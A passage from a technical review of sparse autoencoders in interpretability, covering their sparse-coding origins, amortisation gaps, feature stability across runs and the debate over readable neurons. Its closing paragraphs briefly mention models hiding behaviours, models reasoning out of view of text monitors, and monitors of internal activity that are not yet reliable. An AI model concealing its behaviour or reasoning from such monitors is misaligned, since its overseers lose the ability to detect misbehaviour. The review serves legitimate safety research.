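| Penalty | log(1 + x²) | \|x\| | \|x\| |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
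| How the method finds a code | Optimisation for each patch | Optimisation for each vector | One pass through an encoder |
| What the sparse units represent | Neurons in V1 | Factors of meaning | Candidate features |

The last row shows the largest conceptual change. In 1996, the pixels were the data and the sparse coefficients stood for neurons. In an SAE, the activations of the network's neurons are the data, and the sparse units are hidden causes inferred from them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes this reversal in a footnote. The equivalent in neuroscience would be to record from many V1 neurons and run sparse coding on the recordings.

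The 1996 model explains why a single neuron might represent one meaningful thing, whereas work on SAEs starts from neurons that do not. A physiologist can test the model by recording from a cell in V1 and comparing its activity with a coefficient. But if superposition is real, a feature has no neuron of its own to record from, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the feature makes sense to people and whether changing it alters the network's output as expected.

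SAEs derive partly from Olshausen and Field's work. Zhang and colleagues cite both the 1996 and 1997 papers for dictionary learning. Yun and colleagues, who included Olshausen, cite neither. Cunningham and colleagues describe their task as equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and cite the 1997 paper for it. Bricken and colleagues use compressed sensing to explain why the problem is solvable, call their encoder an approximation to "more powerful sparse coding algorithms" and thank Olshausen for comments. Trenton Bricken, who first proposed SAEs within that team, was also interested in brains. His doctoral dissertation, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), presents sparsity as a link between brains and AI and includes the team's 2023 paper as a chapter. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes SAEs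 as built directly on decades of sparse coding and dictionary learning, and cites the 1996 paper first.

The problem and objective function of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from Olshausen and Field, and the encoder comes from machine learning. The 2023 papers were motivated by superposition, and their case for SAEs does not depend on whether V1 uses a sparse code.

### The amortisation gap

An SAE computes all its coefficients in one pass, so its units cannot compete with each other as the elements did in the 1996 inner loop. The resulting loss of quality is the amortisation gap, and more training cannot always remove it. Suppose that only one of d1, d2 and d3 is active at a time, at any strength s. An encoder unit meant to detect d3 outputs ReLU(w·x + b), where w is its list of weights and b is its bias. It should stay silent for d1, however strong d1 is:

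s(w·d1) + b ≤ 0 for every s ≥ 0

Setting s to zero shows that b cannot be positive. Nor can w·d1, because a large enough s would then outweigh the bias. The same argument applies to d2. But d3 = 0.6d1 + 0.8d2, so

w·d3 = 0.6(w·d1) + 0.8(w·d2) ≤ 0

and the unit is silent for d3 as well, at every strength. Any unit that does detect d3 must also respond to d1 or d2 when they are strong enough. For example, with w = d3 and b = −0.8, the unit works if every feature has a strength of 1, since it outputs 0 for d1 and d2 and 0.2 for d3. But when d2 has a strength of 2, the unit outputs 0.8.

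Sparse coding can distinguish the three. If the penalty subtracts 0.1 from what each element receives, as in the earlier example, then at any strength s above 0.1 the inner loop settles on a code in which only the correct element is active. That element's coefficient is s − 0.1.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a more general result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They showed that when N features are stored in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, an encoder with one linear step followed by a ReLU cannot recover every code with up to K active features (K ≥ 2), even when M is large enough for compressed sensing to recover them all.

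The proof uses N inputs, each with a different feature active. The values that the N units receive from these inputs, before the ReLU, form an N×N table. Each unit must detect only its own feature, so the diagonal entries must be positive and all the others must be zero or negative. When two features are active together, each unit receives the sum of two entries. For the two units that should respond, this sum must still equal the correct strength, so the off-diagonal entries must be exactly zero. The rows of such a table are linearly independent. But the inputs have passed through only M dimensions, so at most M rows can be independent, which is a contradiction.

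The theorem rules out an SAE exactly recovering every possible code, but an SAE may still recover most of the codes that occur in practice, so experiments are needed to measure the gap. O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and let each method learn its own dictionary. Sparse coding's codes matched the true ones more than 10 per cent better than the SAE's did.

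Choi and colleagues separated the encoder's errors from the dictionary's by training SAEs on artificial data, then keeping each dictionary fixed and optimising the codes afresh. With 3,072 elements, the SAE had learned the dictionary almost perfectly, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Optimising the codes raised this to 0.98. With 12,288 elements, the SAE had learned the dictionary poorly, so optimising the codes only raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.17.

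Nobody knows the true codes of a real language model, so O'Neill and colleagues measured interpretability instead. They trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small and took 500 features from each. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature, and a second copy used the explanation to predict which pieces of text would activate the feature. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for an autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in its encoder. Sparse coding did not keep the advantage it had on artificial data. They think they had not tuned sparse coding well enough, and they have not explained why the extra layer helped so much.

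### Can the older methods scale?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before choosing SAEs, partly because SAEs could handle billions of examples. Newer work has weakened this argument. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary. It generalises k-means clustering by allowing each data point to belong to several clusters at once. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab estimated that a simple version would take more than 30 days to learn a dictionary large enough for a language model. Their faster version, DB-KSVD, does this in eight minutes. It was competitive with SAEs on all six metrics of SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The researchers suggest that the two methods may perform alike, despite being so different, because both are close to the limit of what the problem allows. The tests may also be unable to detect the differences.

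Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA throughout training. The plain version failed badly on Pythia-160M, a small language model, where 9,767 of the 12,288 dictionary elements never became active. The cause was the same shrinkage as in the three-element example, where the penalty reduced d3's coefficient from 1 to 0.9. When they recalculated the active coefficients without the penalty, every element became active, and the dictionary explained 92 per cent of the variance, up from 69 per cent.

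Choi and colleagues' full method, ConSDL, also discourages near-duplicate elements from being active together. Across two vision models and two language models, codes from different training runs agreed 36 per cent better than the average for six types of SAE, and 13 per cent better than the best of them. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and they have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

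### Can an algorithm be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues had another reason to prefer SAEs, which applies even against better classical algorithms. They worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so the model is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should have similar computational power.

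The proof about the encoder unit in the three-element example also applies to a ReLU neuron in the model's next layer, which cannot detect d3 while ignoring d1 and d2 at every strength. If the model has no other way to read d3, an algorithm that reports d3 is describing a pattern in the activations that the model does not use as a separate feature.

O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction too tight, because a transformer's representations result from many rounds of computation. Two layers are in fact enough for d3. If x₁ and x₂ are the activities of the two neurons, the quantity

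ReLU(x₁/0.6) − ReLU(x₁/0.6 − x₂/0.8)

equals s when d3 is active at strength s, and zero for d1 and d2 at any strength. A model with several layers left to run could therefore read features that a single-layer encoder misses. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and neither interpretability scores nor agreement between training runs can settle it.

To test this directly, researchers could take a feature that optimisation finds but a one-pass encoder misses, add it to the model's activations and measure the effect on the output. They could then do the same with the features it overlaps. If later layers treat d3 only as a mixture, its effect should be close to 0.6 times the effect of d1 plus 0.8 times the effect of d2. A deviation larger than arbitrary mixtures produce would be evidence that the model uses d3 as a separate feature. Researchers already have the tools for this test. Cunningham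 and colleagues edited a model's activations along SAE features to change which name it predicted at the end of a sentence, and needed fewer edits than with principal components.

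## Do language models contain the sparse features that the method assumes?

An SAE treats an activation vector as the sum of a few fixed directions, with strengths that vary independently. Olshausen and Field made the same assumptions about image patches. Training an SAE produces a dictionary and a sparse code even if these assumptions are false for the language model. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have to test the assumptions indirectly.

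### When the sparsest code is wrong

Suppose an algorithm already has exactly the right dictionary, consisting of d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. Features d1 and d2 are both active at strength 1, so the input is (1, 1). The true code is (1, 1, 0), which has a penalty of 2 when S = |x|. But

1.25 d3 + 0.25 d1 = (0.75, 1) + (0.25, 0) = (1, 1)

and this code has a penalty of only 1.5, the lowest of any exact code. An algorithm that minimises the penalty will therefore report a strong d3, which was absent, and miss d2 altogether. The logarithmic penalty leads to the same mistake (1.00 against 1.39). Counting active elements doesn't help either, since both codes have two.

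The mistake is possible because two dimensions are too few for two active features. If two different codes, each with at most K active elements, produce the same input, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2K elements that adds up to zero. So if no set of 2K elements can cancel out this way, each input has only one code with K or fewer active elements. The example meets this condition for K = 1, because no two of d1, d2 and d3 point in the same direction. For K = 2, all three would have to be linearly independent, which is impossible in two dimensions.

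Language model layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they can satisfy this condition more easily. However, an SAE also has to learn the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that only one dictionary will work if three conditions hold. Every activation vector must be an exact sum of at most K features from a set of M. No combination of 2K features may come close to cancelling out. Every set of K features must occur together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Any other dictionary that rebuilds every vector must use at least K elements for some input, and one with fewer than M elements must use at least 2K.

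The last condition is hard to meet because there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets of 20 active features out of 10,000, and many of them would make no sense in a real text. The theorem also assumes that the features exist, as Peng and colleagues point out, so it can't be evidence that they do.

Their other main theorem, which is easier to test, guarantees that an SAE too small to hold every feature will recover the most common ones. The guarantee covers a feature if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. This guarantee is weak. If the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n², it covers roughly √m features for an SAE with m elements, or about 360 out of 131,072, up to a constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. If the theory is right, SAEs of different sizes, or SAEs trained on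 different texts, should recover the same common features.

### Do separate SAEs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 elements and received the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired up their features to make the partners as similar as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary elements. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

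The first two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. About 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with about 131,000 elements, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent of their features.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to unrelated word fragments. A single SAE therefore misses features that people would recognise as meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

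Agreement between runs also depends on the design of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. SAEs with a ReLU and the |x| penalty agreed more closely. Choi and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 Small, with a consistency score of 0.86 for the ReLU type and 0.79 for TopK. An SAE based on matching pursuit did worse than TopK on this score (0.64) but better on another (0.87 against 0.83), so the ranking depends partly on the measure. Features that are stable between runs can still be wrong. For example, given the input (1, 1) and the right dictionary, every run that minimises |x| will give d3 and d1.

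Peng and colleagues report more agreement between SAEs. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 elements on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 elements, 73 per cent of the elements for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a close match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their elements. The median overlap for principal components was 1 per cent, so similarity between the collections cannot easily explain the overlap between SAEs.

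These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Thirty per cent of 131,000 elements is about 39,000, nearly ten times the number in the 4,096-element SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to have matches in all the other SAEs, although some common features had none. Most likely, SAEs agree on many common features and differ on the rest. But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and their theory is hard to refute because they don't predict how many features should be stable.

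They also offer an explanation of feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one feature of a small SAE. Suppose an SAE has only two elements to describe pets. The most efficient choice is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so no element responds to all pets. With a third element, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The general feature should therefore disappear and later return as the SAE grows.

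Peng and colleagues found this pattern for text beginning with the letter "a". The smallest SAE had a general feature that detected at least 88 per cent of the cases for each of four two-letter beginnings. In the SAE with 2,048 elements, the general feature detected only 24 per cent of the cases beginning with "ab", because a narrower feature detected them instead. In the SAE with 131,072 elements, the general feature again detected at least 93 per cent of each group, and the narrower features were still present. The drop disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more elements at once, so an overly strict limit on active elements may be the main cause.

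### Features that depend on each other

The sparseness penalty treats coefficients as independent. An SAE also adds up the penalty over all the words of a text, or all the patches of an image, so it treats neighbouring vectors as unrelated. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), Lubana and colleagues (2026) objected that this ignores the structure of text over time. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues made the corresponding objection for images. They studied DINOv2, a vision model that computes a vector for each patch of an image, and found that a patch's neighbours explained more of its vector than the same number of random patches from the same image.

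For example, four patches in a row might all show grass. One code uses feature A at strength 1 in every patch, while another alternates between features A and B at the same strength. If both codes reconstruct the patches equally well, ordinary SAE training favours neither, because the sparsity penalty is 4 for both. Mencattini and colleagues found that SAEs do break up objects this way, using different features for neighbouring patches of the same region.

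Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of patch i into a smooth part sᵢ, which neighbours should share, and a local part rᵢ for edges and small objects. The cost includes a term proportional to

Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

summed over neighbouring patches i and j. If the smooth parts use feature A throughout, this sum is 0. If they alternate between A and B, each of the three neighbouring pairs contributes 2, for a total of 6. A further term encourages the local parts to differ between neighbours, so that they don't take over the job of the smooth parts.

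Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. But Mencattini and colleagues built the data from the same mixture of smooth and local parts that Spatial-SAE assumes, which gives it an advantage. The results on DINOv2 are more informative. For all four types of SAE that they modified, the features matched concepts better and covered whole regions more often. However, reconstruction was less accurate, mostly in fine spatial detail.

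The method also assumes that each feature has a fixed direction. Other researchers have found that some properties form curved surfaces in activation space, which no single direction can represent. Peng and colleagues respond that a small group of features with fixed directions can produce such a surface if their strengths are correlated, and they found such groups for dates and colours. This explanation requires dropping the assumption that features are independent.

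### Are neurons readable after all?

The argument for SAEs started from neurons that respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original example with Chris Olah in 2019. In an image model, a car feature appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

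Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends what it detects to related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were arbitrary.

Cammarata's estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata splits each neuron into two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activations. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, but cautions that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many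 weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, the "do it yourself" neuron could count as having one job or two.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then ran more formal tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many subnetworks called experts. When they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

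To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues grouped its activations by which parts of the network caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for the great majority of the effect. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron evaluated. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is lenient because random text is rarely related to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

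Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and updates. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool, but it adds "John" in both cases because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This result is narrower than Cammarata's because it doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

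Tigges and colleagues measured sparseness in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The number also grew with model size in the three other families of dense models, which have no router.

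| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues reported also leaves out one expert, which processes every token and which they did not alter. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together. Some of the apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router.

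These measurements suggest that readable neurons would not be enough to make a large model easy to understand. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear description, nobody could read them all to explain a single token. The measurements do not contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

Sparse, readable neurons would make language models more like the 1996 model, in which each unit stood for a neuron, represented one pattern and was usually close to inactive. Researchers could then study a network by recording from one neuron at a time, as physiologists study V1, and would have less need for SAEs. The sparsity would have a different cause, though. An explicit penalty made the 1996 model sparse, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that they could delete weak activations from a trained model.

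Even if a model's neurons are readable, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and superposition throughout the network would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a result from breaking down a model's parameters, in which the neuron layers had fewer active components than neurons. If Linsefors is right, the new findings weaken the case for SAEs trained on neurons, like Bricken and colleagues', more than the case for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

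### SAEs in practice

An SAE could be useful even if its features were not the ones a model uses, but the practical record of SAEs so far is mixed. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, towards methods it could judge by their results on specific problems.

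SAEs have an advantage over classifiers when researchers don't know what to look for. An SAE learns its dictionary without the labelled examples that a classifier needs, so it may reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. In 2025, Peng and colleagues advised researchers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

A model's neurons are now an alternative to SAE features, and using them requires no extra training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually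 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. An auditor also used neurons to help find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training.

Anthropic, where much of the early work on SAEs took place, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of misbehaviour. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while there has been more progress on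 tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
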